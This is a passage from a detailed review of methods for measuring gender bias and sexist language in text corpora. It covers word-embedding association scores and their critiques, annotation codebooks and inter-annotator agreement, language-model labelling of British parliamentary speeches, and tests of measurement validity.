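The typical occupation also had only a slight gender association. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the strongest evidence of stereotyping comes from the occupations with the most extreme values. Bolukbasi and colleagues nevertheless took the average as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component.

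Caliskan and colleagues based their test on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. If someone is faster when male names share a key with career words than when they share one with family words, psychologists infer that the person associates men with careers. Caliskan's test uses the cosine similarity between word vectors instead of speed. The team used the same word lists as the psychologists and word embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text.

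| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn that the "subjects" of their test are words. The first column therefore compares a difference with the variation among people, while the second compares a difference with the variation among a few words, so the first row doesn't show that the web is more biased about careers than people are.

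Their scores for 50 occupations also correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in each occupation. This is good evidence that embeddings capture something real, but it leaves open whether the scores measure prejudice or just who does which job.

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared occupations' scores in the Google News embedding with employment figures and with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male each job is. The ratings alone explained 66% of the variation in the scores, and employment alone explained 41%. When the team used both together, the ratings still predicted the scores but employment no longer did so significantly. This suggests the embedding was closer to the stereotypes than to the workforce, but the two effects are difficult to separate because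 the ratings and the employment figures probably overlap a good deal.

The team's main contribution was to measure change over time, using a separate embedding for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The relation between scores and employment was much the same in each decade, so it is reasonable to compare scores from 1910 and 1990. Words about intelligence, such as "logical", became more associated with women over the century, especially after the 1960s. Words about appearance, such as "attractive", showed no significant trend.

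The adjectives' gender associations changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, which Garg and colleagues connect to the women's movement. The timing is consistent with this, but who wrote books and what they wrote about were changing too. Underwood and colleagues found that the share of description given to women in fiction began to recover at about the same time. Results for single words are less reliable. For example, "hysterical" was among the five most feminine adjectives in 1920 and outside the top 100 by 1990, yet in the Google News embedding it is still more feminine than "emotional".

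There is also evidence that associations in text match those in people's minds. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) measured gender associations in 25 languages and compared them with psychological tests of 656,636 people. The associations in a language strongly predicted those of its speakers. This correlation could arise because people learn stereotypes from what they read or because they write down the ones they already have.

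### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. For every word that is not female or male by definition, they subtracted the part of its list of numbers that lies along the gender direction and rescaled the rest. This leaves "nurse" exactly as close to "he" as to "she". In the two-number example, the same step would move "salary", "office", "home" and "wedding" to the same point. But an embedding with 300 numbers per word has 299 other directions, and words that were neighbours mostly stay neighbours.

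Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that word embeddings keep much of their gender information after the gender direction is removed. They took the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine words, removed the gender direction, and used a program to sort the words into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. After the removal, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

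Some of the associations that survived may not reflect prejudice. The most feminine words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most masculine included "rookie" and "training camp", so a program could separate many of them by topic. Even if topic explains part of the result, a score of zero on the gender direction does not show that a corpus is free of stereotypes.

Checking a word's nearest neighbours partly solves this problem. Gonen and Goldberg calculated the percentage of masculine words among each occupation's nearest neighbours and found that it still correlated with the occupation's original gender score after debiasing. Researchers still need the original gender direction to decide which neighbours are masculine, so this measure can supplement projection but not replace it.

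### Seed words and common words

Seed words are the words that stand for each gender, such as "he" and "she". Maria Antoniak and David Mimno showed in 2021 that bias scores change with the choice of seeds. The 2016 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues gives some idea of how much. They asked crowd workers for words linked to one gender by definition, such as "waitress", and words linked to one by stereotype, such as "sewing". They then checked how often each of ten seed pairs matched these words to the same gender as the workers had.

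| Seed pair | Correct for definitions | Correct for stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| She, he | 92% | 89% |
| Woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| Female, male | 84% | 75% |

A researcher who chose "female" and "male" would put a quarter of the stereotyped words on the wrong side. Marked terms such as "male nurse" may be part of the reason. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" is on the feminine side of their gender direction, and speculated that such phrases put it there. "Man" can also mean humanity. Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred "he" and "she" partly because these have fewer other senses, but "he" also has a generic sense, so in a corpus full of generic masculines, the numbers for "he" partly represent people in general.

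Researchers could fix much of this by using several word pairs and reporting how the result changes when each one is left out. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined their ten pairs into the single direction the pairs had most in common. Combining pairs does not help with a fault they share, such as the generic use of "he", "his" and "himself".

Word frequency causes a different error. In the English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its context. A sound measure should show no gender association in the shuffled text. Yet with two popular embedding methods, common words still came out masculine, and the effect was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. With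 one of the two methods, rare words came out feminine.

Comparing a common word such as "doctor" with a rare one such as "midwife" could therefore produce a gender difference from frequency alone. Valentini and colleagues tested an alternative based on pointwise mutual information, which researchers also use for adjectives. It compares how likely a word is to occur near words for women and near words for men. If "salary" occurs near 0.3% of the mentions of women and 0.2% of the mentions of men, its score is log₂(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.58, even if there are many more mentions of men. In the shuffled text, this score did not clearly depend on frequency, though it was slightly masculine throughout.

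Pointwise mutual information uses only words that occur together, so it misses associations that come from shared neighbours, which are part of what made embeddings attractive. A researcher who wants to keep the embedding could instead compare only words of similar frequency, or calculate the same scores on shuffled text and use them as the baseline.

### Whether abstract words are masculine

The objections about seeds and frequency both matter for a large new study. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) scored about 103,000 English words and phrases along a gender direction built from five seed pairs. They did this in 12 language models, including older word embeddings and recent models. They then compared each term's score with people's ratings of how concrete it is (as "rock" is) or abstract (as "justice" is),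 on a scale from 1 for the most abstract to 5 for the most concrete.

Masculine terms were more abstract than feminine terms. The correlation between masculine association and concreteness averaged −0.174 across the models. Average concreteness was 3.42 for the most feminine tenth of terms and 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan conclude that gender is "a core organizing principle" of concepts and that changing the roles of women and men needs to go along with broader cultural change.

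The effect is small for such a broad conclusion. Squaring the correlation shows that gender association accounts for about 3% of the variation in concreteness. Comparing the two extreme tenths makes the gap look bigger because it leaves out the 80% of terms in between. For single words, the correlation was −0.085, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. It was stronger for phrases, at −0.252, but the frequency, length and part of speech of the words in them explained about half of that.

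The results consistently support the finding. The overall correlation was negative in all 12 models. Within topics, the more abstract words were also more masculine in 33 of 35 cases. Controlling for word frequency hardly changed the result for single words, which answers much of Valentini and colleagues' objection. The pattern also appeared in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian. The 12 models are probably not independent tests, since much of their training text is likely to overlap, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

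Grammar could explain some of it. One of the seed pairs was "him" and "her", but "her" is also the feminine form of "his", so writers put it directly before nouns, as in "her coat". They don't do this with "him". This could make nouns, which are often concrete, look more feminine than they are. Recalculating without that pair would show how much it matters. Grammar is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the team used words for relatives and social roles as seeds in the four other languages.

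Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan's claim about verbs has the same problem. They found that verbs and adverbs were more masculine than nouns for things, and they suggest that men "are afforded dynamic representations as verbs" while women appear as static nouns. But a verb can be close to "he" without men performing the action. Adjectives and nouns for events were also abstract but not masculine, so abstraction alone does not predict gender.

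Their evidence from outside text is also modest. Google Images showed a larger share of male faces for abstract words, with a correlation of −0.22, but this figure counts words with no faces as 0% male. Without those words, the correlation was −0.07. When people named the first words that came to mind, abstract prompts led to more masculine answers, with an average correlation of −0.18. But the same 12 models scored the answers for gender, so any error in the seeds would affect this result too. The study is good evidence that abstract words are slightly more masculine in online English, but weak evidence that gender organises concepts in general.

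### When the sentence specifies a woman

Most of these studies use embeddings that give "plumber" the same list of numbers in every sentence. Newer models such as BERT produce a different list for each use, depending on the surrounding words. In principle this could solve the problem of blending a word's different uses together, since the list for "plumber" in "She is a plumber" could be closer to the lists for feminine words.

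Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and found the direction that best separated its female from male words. They then projected job titles from short sentences onto that direction to score their gender. In sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), the job title often did not score as feminine despite the pronoun. Scores matched the pronoun far more often when the pronoun and job were a stereotypical pairing, and job titles that can refer to anyone scored as masculine even when the sentence was about a woman.

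A researcher therefore can't assume that a contextual model will register the gender of each person in a corpus. The result is weaker evidence about today's chatbots, because Klein and colleagues studied one model, very short sentences and a single direction, and gender information can survive outside such a direction. The two chatbots that Kotek and colleagues tested also rarely got the gender wrong when a text had "he" or "she".

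### The objection from queer studies

All of these measures place words between a female and a male pole, so they leave out nonbinary people. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, argues that the more basic problem is the use of opposed pairs, which make the two sides look symmetrical and hide the inequality between them. The argument draws on queer studies, which examines how categories such as female and male, or gay and straight, support unequal power.

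Calado first objects that a single score merges different kinds of bias. Associating women with motherhood is a stereotype but not necessarily an insult, while "spinster" is an insult. A text can also leave out a group without insulting it. Calado cites research in which less frequent names, typically those of minority groups, got more negative scores, so underrepresentation looked like hostility.

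The second complaint is about treating gendered words as equivalent apart from gender. "Bachelor" and "spinster" both mean an unmarried person, but only "spinster" is pejorative, an asymmetry that Schulz called semantic derogation. Calado repeats Devinney and colleagues' remark that there is no such thing as a spinster's degree. Making the two words equally distant from every neutral word would conceal the asymmetry.

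A reasonable reply is that a measure of binary stereotypes has to represent the binary. The belief that women are emotional and men are rational contrasts two groups, and a researcher could not detect it without using those groups. Calado does not want to abandon the binary either, and praises work that uses the binary to undermine it by adding phrases such as "the pretty doctor" to training data.

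The reply justifies using two poles, but not merging everything into one number or assuming symmetry. Researchers can fix much of this by reporting a word's similarity to women and to men separately, as Bailey and colleagues did, and by measuring insults, stereotypes and absence with different tests.

### Who made the claim, and about whom

The results for hysteria in The Guardian already raised the problem that an association score doesn't show whether a writer agrees with a stereotype. It also doesn't show who made the claim or which women it was about. A Victorian doctor who calls women hysterical and a novelist who gives the same opinion to a villain both put "women" near "hysterical". *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) similarly objects that the Word Embedding Association Test score combines explicit and implicit bias and so measures neither properly.

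The score also hides differences between writers. In an early draft of their paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) compared their result to an average over everyone who had written the text, and noted that they could not observe how much those people varied. A few writers who constantly call women hysterical could produce the same score as many who do so occasionally.

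With enough text, a researcher can train a separate embedding for each group of writers, or for narrators and characters. It is harder to tell whether a writer agrees with an association, because that depends on the individual sentence. A researcher who finds that "hysterical" is associated with women in a newspaper still has to read the articles that use the word to find out whether their writers agree.

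## Labelling sexist language with people and with language models

Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, discuss a catalogue entry for a Scottish archive's papers on Dr Susan Binnie Anderson. As "a young married woman with two small children", Anderson found it hard to keep her medical career going. She tried twice to return full-time, "but this just wasn't to be". The entry contains no insult or marked term, so a word list would not flag it. One reader may object that it treats marriage and motherhood as the natural end of a woman's career, and another may reply that it only reports what happened. When a complaint depends on what a passage implies, researchers have people or language models read each passage and label it.

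### From a critique to a codebook

Labellers follow a codebook, a set of written rules that turns a critique into categories. It defines each category, gives examples, and usually includes a procedure for doubtful cases.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, wrote a codebook for labelling 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They counted a comment as sexist if it belittled or stereotyped women, discriminated against them, or excused harm to them. The codebook illustrates eight types of sexism, including victim-blaming and benevolent sexism (flattering or protective talk that limits what women may do). It also illustrates five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, such as criticism of discrimination and a woman's own account of mistreatment. These two examples help labellers distinguish using sexist language from mentioning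 it, which word counts and embeddings can't do. Pairs of similar comments, one sexist and one not, show labellers where the boundary lies.

*Developing a Multilingual Annotated Corpus of Misogyny and Aggression* (2020) describes a temporary "unclear" tag for doubtful cases. The team used it to find ambiguous texts, discussed them with the labellers, wrote extra guidelines, and left the tag out of the final data. The extra guidelines improve the codebook, but leaving out the tag makes the final labels look more certain than the labellers were.

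### How much labellers agree

Researchers usually have at least two people label the same passages and report how often they agree. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it.

| | Ben: sexist | Ben: not sexist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: sexist | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana: not sexist | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 sentences. Each of them calls 30% of the sentences sexist, so if they had labelled at random at that rate, both would have chosen "sexist" for 9% of the sentences (0.3 × 0.3) and "not sexist" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 58%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

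κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If Ana and Ben had each called only 15 sentences sexist and had agreed on five of those, they would still have agreed on 80 of the 100, but kappa would have been 0.22.

Suppose all 20 of Ana and Ben's disagreements are about jokes. Kappa is 0.52 whether the codebook has no rule for jokes or they both understand the rule and Ben finds the jokes harmless. In the first case, adding a rule might settle most of the disagreements, but in the second, a stricter rule would only make one of them record an opinion they don't hold.

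Bazaid and Zubiaga's data include some evidence about why labellers disagree. Three native speakers labelled all the comments in each dialect, and their agreement was 0.53 on a version of kappa for more than two people. When they unknowingly relabelled comments from earlier batches, each person's agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.86. All of them got at least 95% of the clear test cases right. Yet one Moroccan labeller called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%.

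This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. The codebook could still be at fault, because someone who misreads a rule may misread it the same way every time. Asking labellers for their reasons is a better test of the codebook.

Taking the majority vote hides any real difference of view between labellers. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) grouped people by how they labelled tweets, rather than by demographic traits, and trained a language model to imitate each group. Labels are hard to predict from what is known about a person. *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (2024) found no correlation between labellers' attitudes and their labels, though ethnicity did seem to be related to the labels.

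### Labelling an archive's catalogue

The labelling of the Edinburgh catalogue shows how a codebook can cause disagreement. For *Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2022), five people spent about 400 hours applying 11 labels to 400,000 words of the catalogue.

| Category | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person name | Feminine, masculine, non-binary, unknown | "Niecks" is unknown if the description has no gendered word for this person |
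| Linguistic | Gendered pronoun, gendered role, generalisation | "Ladies" is a gendered role in "Ladies Needlework" |
| Contextual | Stereotype, omission, occupation, empowering | "Picasso and his mistress" is an omission because it leaves out her name |

The team added "omission" after archivists said in interviews that the catalogue gave much less detail about women than about men. It became the most common contextual label. "Empowering" was meant for reclaimed insults such as "queer", but the only person who used it gave it a different meaning. Nobody used the "non-binary" label.

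The team measured agreement with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the applied labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the labeller found). When the team compared the labellers with each other, F1 was between 0.71 and 0.99 for gendered roles and pronouns, but no higher than 0.57 for stereotypes, 0.56 for generalisations and 0.48 for omissions.

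The codebook at least partly caused two of the low scores. Labellers confused generalisations with gendered roles, so the team rewrote the definition afterwards. A clearer rule for omissions would have prevented a disagreement in which one labeller accepted an incomplete name if the full name appeared anywhere in the collection's descriptions, while two others wanted it in the same description.

In the 2025 study, Havens and colleagues used the combined labels to train classifiers, programs that label new text. They avoided large pre-trained models to keep biases from other texts out of the classifiers. These are the results for the basic classifier.

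| | Precision | Recall | F1 | People's F1 with each other | People's F1 with the combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Stereotype | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The classifier's score measures agreement with the combined labels, so the last column is the fairer comparison. By that measure, people did better than the classifier on omissions and about as well on stereotypes. Even this comparison slightly favours people, because their own labels are part of the combined set. Comparing the classifier's score with the fourth column instead makes it seem much better than people. Giving the classifier information about which words were gendered raised its F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02.

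The team then showed the labels to ten archivists, librarians and other heritage professionals at the university. Several of the labels would have made their work harder:

- They worried that the labels marked words for removal. Old records often name a woman only as "Mrs MacDonald", and one participant said that "if you lose 'Mrs.' then you lose all of their identity". Another had used a "Mrs" to identify a woman in a portrait, and then discovered that her money had helped to build the couple's art collection. The team explained that it did not intend the labels for removing words.
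- "Housekeeping" had no occupation label, because the codebook counted only paid job titles. A codebook meant to expose bias had therefore left out much of women's work.
- Elizabeth II was "unknown", because the description contained no gendered word for her. One participant objected that this hid a woman in power.
- Two participants had no use for a label on every pronoun. They wanted to see only the pronouns that carried an assumption about gender.

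The participants were more interested in what kind of language the classifier had flagged than in the charts of its correct and incorrect labels, which nobody asked about. Their longest argument was about the stereotype label on a woman's collection of news cuttings, whose subjects included housekeeping. One participant said, "You could be doing her a huge injustice if her life's mission was housekeeping." Another thought the stereotype was in summarising a woman's reading as "general interests". A clearer definition might not settle this, because they disagreed about the woman as well as the label.

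They did think the classifier could help choose which descriptions an archivist should review first, and its high precision makes it suitable for this. But it missed nearly half of the omissions, so an archivist could not assume that the unflagged descriptions had none.

### Rewriting a codebook with its users

In most labelling projects, researchers write the codebook and labellers apply it. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) let the labellers change the codebook. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries, many of them activists or journalists, worked on news reports of feminicide (also called femicide).

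The team drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices from existing guides. Good practices included making the killer the subject of the sentence ("he killed his wife"), mentioning his earlier violence, and giving a helpline number. Bad practices included blaming the victim, using sensational language, and quoting a neighbour who calls the killer a good father.

Fifty people discussed the draft at an online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese. One of its examples of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, or crime of passion, a phrase with a long history of excusing men who kill women. The Spanish example therefore also fits a category that the English one doesn't, excusing the perpetrator. If the team had kept both, a difference between English and Spanish newspapers could have come from the translation alone.

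Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, since countries document crimes differently. The team gave up on a single list and held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 participants, and English, with 14. It was still discussing a Portuguese workshop when it published.

The participants changed the list considerably. They added photographs to the material to be labelled, and proposed new categories for passive sentences that excuse the killer and for reports that focus on him and neglect the victim. One group pointed out that in the Caribbean, the phrase "machete blows" can mark the people in a story as poor, so the team refined the category for language that treats people as outsiders. English speakers discussed terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death", while Spanish speakers wanted the list to follow Latin American legal definitions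 of feminicide.

Gao and colleagues call their aim "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that a group negotiates to build a tool for a particular context. The members don't have to agree about everything or expect their list to work elsewhere. The approach worked better in Spanish, because most participants came from Latin America and knew similar laws and news media. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and had much less in common.

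The team acknowledges that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. The participants' consensus is good evidence of what informed critics object to, but weaker evidence of how other readers would judge the articles. The list also puts passive sentences and justifications of the crime under one label, "excuse perpetrator". Since reporters often have practical reasons to use the passive, a count of this label would include harmless sentences along with real excuses.

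### Two centuries of Parliament

People can't read millions of speeches, so Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They searched Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, from 1803 to 2005 for words about women and voting, and found 6,531 speeches in the House of Commons. The search missed some mockery, including a 1920 speech in which a Mr Hopkins joked that babies might get the vote next, with "a procession of perambulators going to the poll". His speech didn't match because he didn't use "women" close enough to "vote".

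The model first labelled each speech as for women's political rights, against them, both, or irrelevant. It judged 55% irrelevant, which left 2,942. It then labelled these for two kinds of sexism from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published in 1996. The prompt defined them roughly as follows:

- Hostile sexism degrades, blames or seeks to control women.
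- Benevolent sexism credits women as a class with admired traits, such as purity or tenderness, and uses this to justify restricting their roles.

A speech could contain both kinds. For each kind it found, the model had to choose a subtype and copy a supporting quotation. It also received up to five speeches from before and after, to help it resolve references and detect irony.

To check the labels, a man and a woman with experience of historical political texts each spent about 40 hours reading 300 of the speeches. They labelled the speeches separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The first column of kappas below measures agreement between the two readers before the discussion, and the other columns measure each model's agreement with the labels they settled on.

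| | Two readers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For or against | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Hostile sexism | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Benevolent sexism | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

This doesn't mean that Claude recognises sexism better than people do. Khursheed and colleagues point out that the models were compared with labels the readers had discussed, which are cleaner than the labels used to compare the readers with each other. The four models agreed fairly well on whether a speech was for or against (kappas from 0.56 to 0.78), but the team doesn't report how well they agreed on sexism. DeepSeek was the closest to the readers on hostile sexism and the furthest from them on benevolent sexism, so the choice of model could change the findings.

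When Claude labelled a speech sexist, the readers usually agreed (precision 0.77 to 0.86). But it missed more than half of the cases they found (recall 0.43 to 0.46), so its estimates of how often speeches are sexist are probably too low.

| Speeches containing sexism | Claude, all relevant speeches | Readers, sample |
|---|---|---|
| Against women's political rights | 54% | 77% (23 of 30) |
| For women's political rights | 21% | 38% (36 of 96) |

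Opponents were more sexist than supporters by either measure, and their sexism was more often hostile. Mr Labouchere, for example, called women "nervous, emotional" in 1905. Supporters' sexism was mostly benevolent. Sir George Bowyer, who wanted women to vote, proposed in 1867 that they vote on paper because it would be "manifestly indecorous" for them to attend the hustings.

The main trend is a fall in hostile sexism, which appeared in 60% of the sexist speeches from 1870 to 1899 and in 27% to 30% of those after 1929. Benevolent sexism stayed between 74% and 83%. The team suggests that overt hostility became less acceptable in Parliament.

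A simpler explanation is that opponents gave a smaller share of the relevant speeches, down from 35% in 1870–1899 to 6% after 1950. Over the whole period, about 44% of opposing speeches contained hostile sexism, compared with 4% of supporting ones. If these rates, and those for mixed speeches, had never changed, the hostile share of sexist speeches would still have fallen from about 56% to 29%, which is nearly all of the reported fall. Tracking only opposing speeches would better test whether MPs became less willing to express hostility, although fewer than 50 such speeches date from after 1950.

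### Whether one definition fits 1820 and 2020

The study provides little evidence about 1820, because only 39 of the relevant speeches date from before 1870. A random sample of 300 from the original 6,531 would contain about two of them, so the human check hardly tests the labels on early speeches. The corpus ends before 2020.

The best reason to use one definition throughout is that a standard that changes over time can hide changes in the speeches. If researchers judged each speech by the norms of its decade, the measured rate of sexism might stay level for two centuries while MPs' views of women changed enormously.

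But a fixed definition from 1996 doesn't show how a speaker compared with his contemporaries. Bowyer's remark about the hustings counts as benevolent sexism, yet he was arguing for women's votes half a century before Parliament granted them. To find out whether an MP was unusually prejudiced for his time, a researcher needs a baseline from the same years, such as other speeches in the same debate. Both comparisons are useful if the researcher says which one the labels support. Havens and colleagues specified theirs in 2022 by telling labellers to judge old descriptions from their own present-day perspective.

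The definition of benevolent sexism is also inconsistent. In the prompt, the speaker must use women's supposed virtues to justify restricting their roles, but one subtype requires only a belief that women have a purity, moral sensitivity or tenderness that men lack. In 1992 the Rev. Ian Paisley praised women's tenderness while welcoming a female Speaker of the House. The team counts this as benevolent sexism, and it fits the subtype, but it is hard to see what role Paisley wanted to keep women out of.

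Two readers could have the same opinion of Paisley's speech and still disagree about its label. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that if a codebook is ambiguous or inconsistent, changing the model may improve agreement with existing labels without fixing the measurement. This matters for the Hansard results because Claude gave the benevolent label to 706 of the 886 speeches it labelled sexist.

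### Irony, quotation and the labeller's own opinions

A reader can catch irony that a word count can't, but Claude sometimes missed it. In 1933 Viscountess Astor spoke up for Indian women's right to vote, and Sir Henry Croft replied that she "would be content, I believe, with one vote for every woman". The human readers took this as a sarcastic suggestion that she would really want more, and labelled the speech hostile. Claude took it as support for her and found no sexism. If Mills is right that campaigns against sexist language led people to express sexism less directly, a model that misses sarcasm will show sexism declining even when the hostility remains.

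To label a speech correctly, people also need more context than a few neighbouring speeches. In 1913 F. E. Smith told the House that nobody would dare to fight an election on female suffrage. One reader labelled this as hostile and against women's rights, and the other labelled it as not sexist and in favour of women's rights. They gave Smith the benefit of the doubt and agreed on the favourable label, although he was one of Parliament's best-known opponents of votes for women.

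Language models can make the opposite mistake and find too much sexism. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, the definition of sexism that their labellers used. They examined 89 comments that it wrongly labelled sexist but that smaller models trained on the human labels got right. Five were counter-speech (replies to sexism), so the model also had trouble distinguishing use from mention. Another 22 were neutral debates about gender roles, money or law.

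The largest group, 35 comments, gave religious or modesty advice, such as telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three labellers had called 23 of these not sexist. Many feminists would agree with the model that at least some of them are sexist, since they tell women how to dress. The model was counted as wrong simply for disagreeing with most of the three labellers, who in each country were two men and one woman aged between 20 and 31.

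Changing a label's definition may not change how a language model applies the label. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Li, 2026) tested this by swapping the definitions attached to the labels in three codebooks for political texts. The models rarely applied the new definitions and mostly kept to the labels' original meanings. A researcher who gives "sexism" an unusual definition may therefore get labels based on the usual one. One way to check is to replace the word with a neutral name, such as "category A".

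Standard accuracy scores can hide differences in how often models label comments as sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra's F1, averaged over the sexist and non-sexist classes, was 0.80, and the best smaller model's was 0.77. But across the test sets, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled 14% to 49% more comments as sexist than the majority of human labellers did, while the smaller models were within about 10%. This difference matters more than the F1 score in a corpus study, because researchers usually publish the rate of sexism.

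Claude erred in the other direction on Hansard, perhaps partly because it had to support every label with a quotation. Researchers therefore can't correct for a model's errors with one general adjustment. To compare two newspapers or two decades, they need a hand-labelled sample from each, because a model that labels one more strictly than the other could create a false difference or hide a real one.

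## Testing whether a measure captures what it claims

Software that agrees with its human labellers can still measure the wrong thing if the labellers followed a poor definition. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the tests that social scientists use for this to computer systems. The first is reliability, which means getting the same result when nothing has changed. One example is a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was probably unreliable.

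A reliable measure can still be consistently wrong, so Jacobs and Wallach also describe seven kinds of validity. Here is how each applies to software that flags sexist sentences in newspapers.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | The highest score goes to a weather report |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | It finds insults but misses "So have you women finished gossiping?" |
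| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | Two such programs rank ten newspapers in unrelated orders |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid measuring something else? | Any angry article gets a high score |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the text? | Readers complain no more about high-scoring articles |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers have good reason to believe? | Speeches against votes for women score no higher than speeches in favour |
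| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | An editor cuts reports about sexism to improve the score |

In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) use the same seven kinds but test the definition separately from the tool. Their example is measuring text that demeans groups such as women. Better software won't help if the definition leaves out slurs. But if the definition includes them and a bug drops them from the total, only the software needs fixing.

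### Reading a random sample

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 sentences, of which 1% are sexist. A detector finds 90% of the sexist sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 5,850 sentences, of which 900 are sexist.

A researcher can find out how often a detector of sexist sentences is right by mixing random samples of flagged and unflagged sentences and reading them without knowing which are which. Only about 15 of every 100 flagged sentences would turn out to be sexist. The reader should also note why each of the others was wrongly flagged. If most of them quote somebody else, the detector fails to distinguish using sexist language from mentioning it. If most contain "bachelor's degree", the word list needs editing.

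Finding out what the detector missed is harder. The 94,150 unflagged sentences include 100 sexist ones, so someone who read 300 would probably find none. But finding none would also be consistent with up to about 1% of the unflagged sentences being sexist, or roughly 940, which is more than the detector found. It is better to read the texts where misses are most likely, as Finkley and colleagues did when they checked the animal stories that their software had labelled neutral.

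### Comparing it with another measure

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten language models. Eight of the tests detected bias. The other two, which use direct questions about stereotypes, gave scores close to zero because most of the models now answer "unknown" or "equal".

The eight tests did not agree about which models were the most biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every test ranks the models in the same order. They got 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12.

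Part of the trouble is that the individual tests were unreliable. If two tests have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the highest correlation we can expect between them is √(*r*₁*r*₂), even if they measure the same thing. A test of written character descriptions had a reliability of 0.39 and a test of agreement with opposed statements had 0.11, so we could expect a correlation of at most about 0.21.

Guey and colleagues think the tests also measure different things. When they added six weaker models, several tests became more reliable, but the rankings still differed. The direction of bias depended on the type of test. Models mostly followed stereotypes when they wrote freely or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, but favoured women when they had to choose between equal job candidates.

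The two most reliable tests, on pronouns and on hiring, complicate this explanation. Across the nine models given both tests, the published scores correlate at 0.54, close to the expected limit of 0.56. Models that followed stereotypes more with pronouns tended to favour women less in hiring. Nine models are too few to rule out chance, and the correlation falls to 0.39 without Mistral Large. Still, unreliable tests may explain more of the disagreement than Guey and colleagues suggest. The researchers did not run these two tests on the weaker models.

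Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a new measure with one that nobody has properly tested gives a false sense of security. For example, two programs that count "female" before job titles would give similar scores, and both scores would rise when a newspaper wrote more about inequality, even if its own language had not become more biased.

### Controlling for topic and genre

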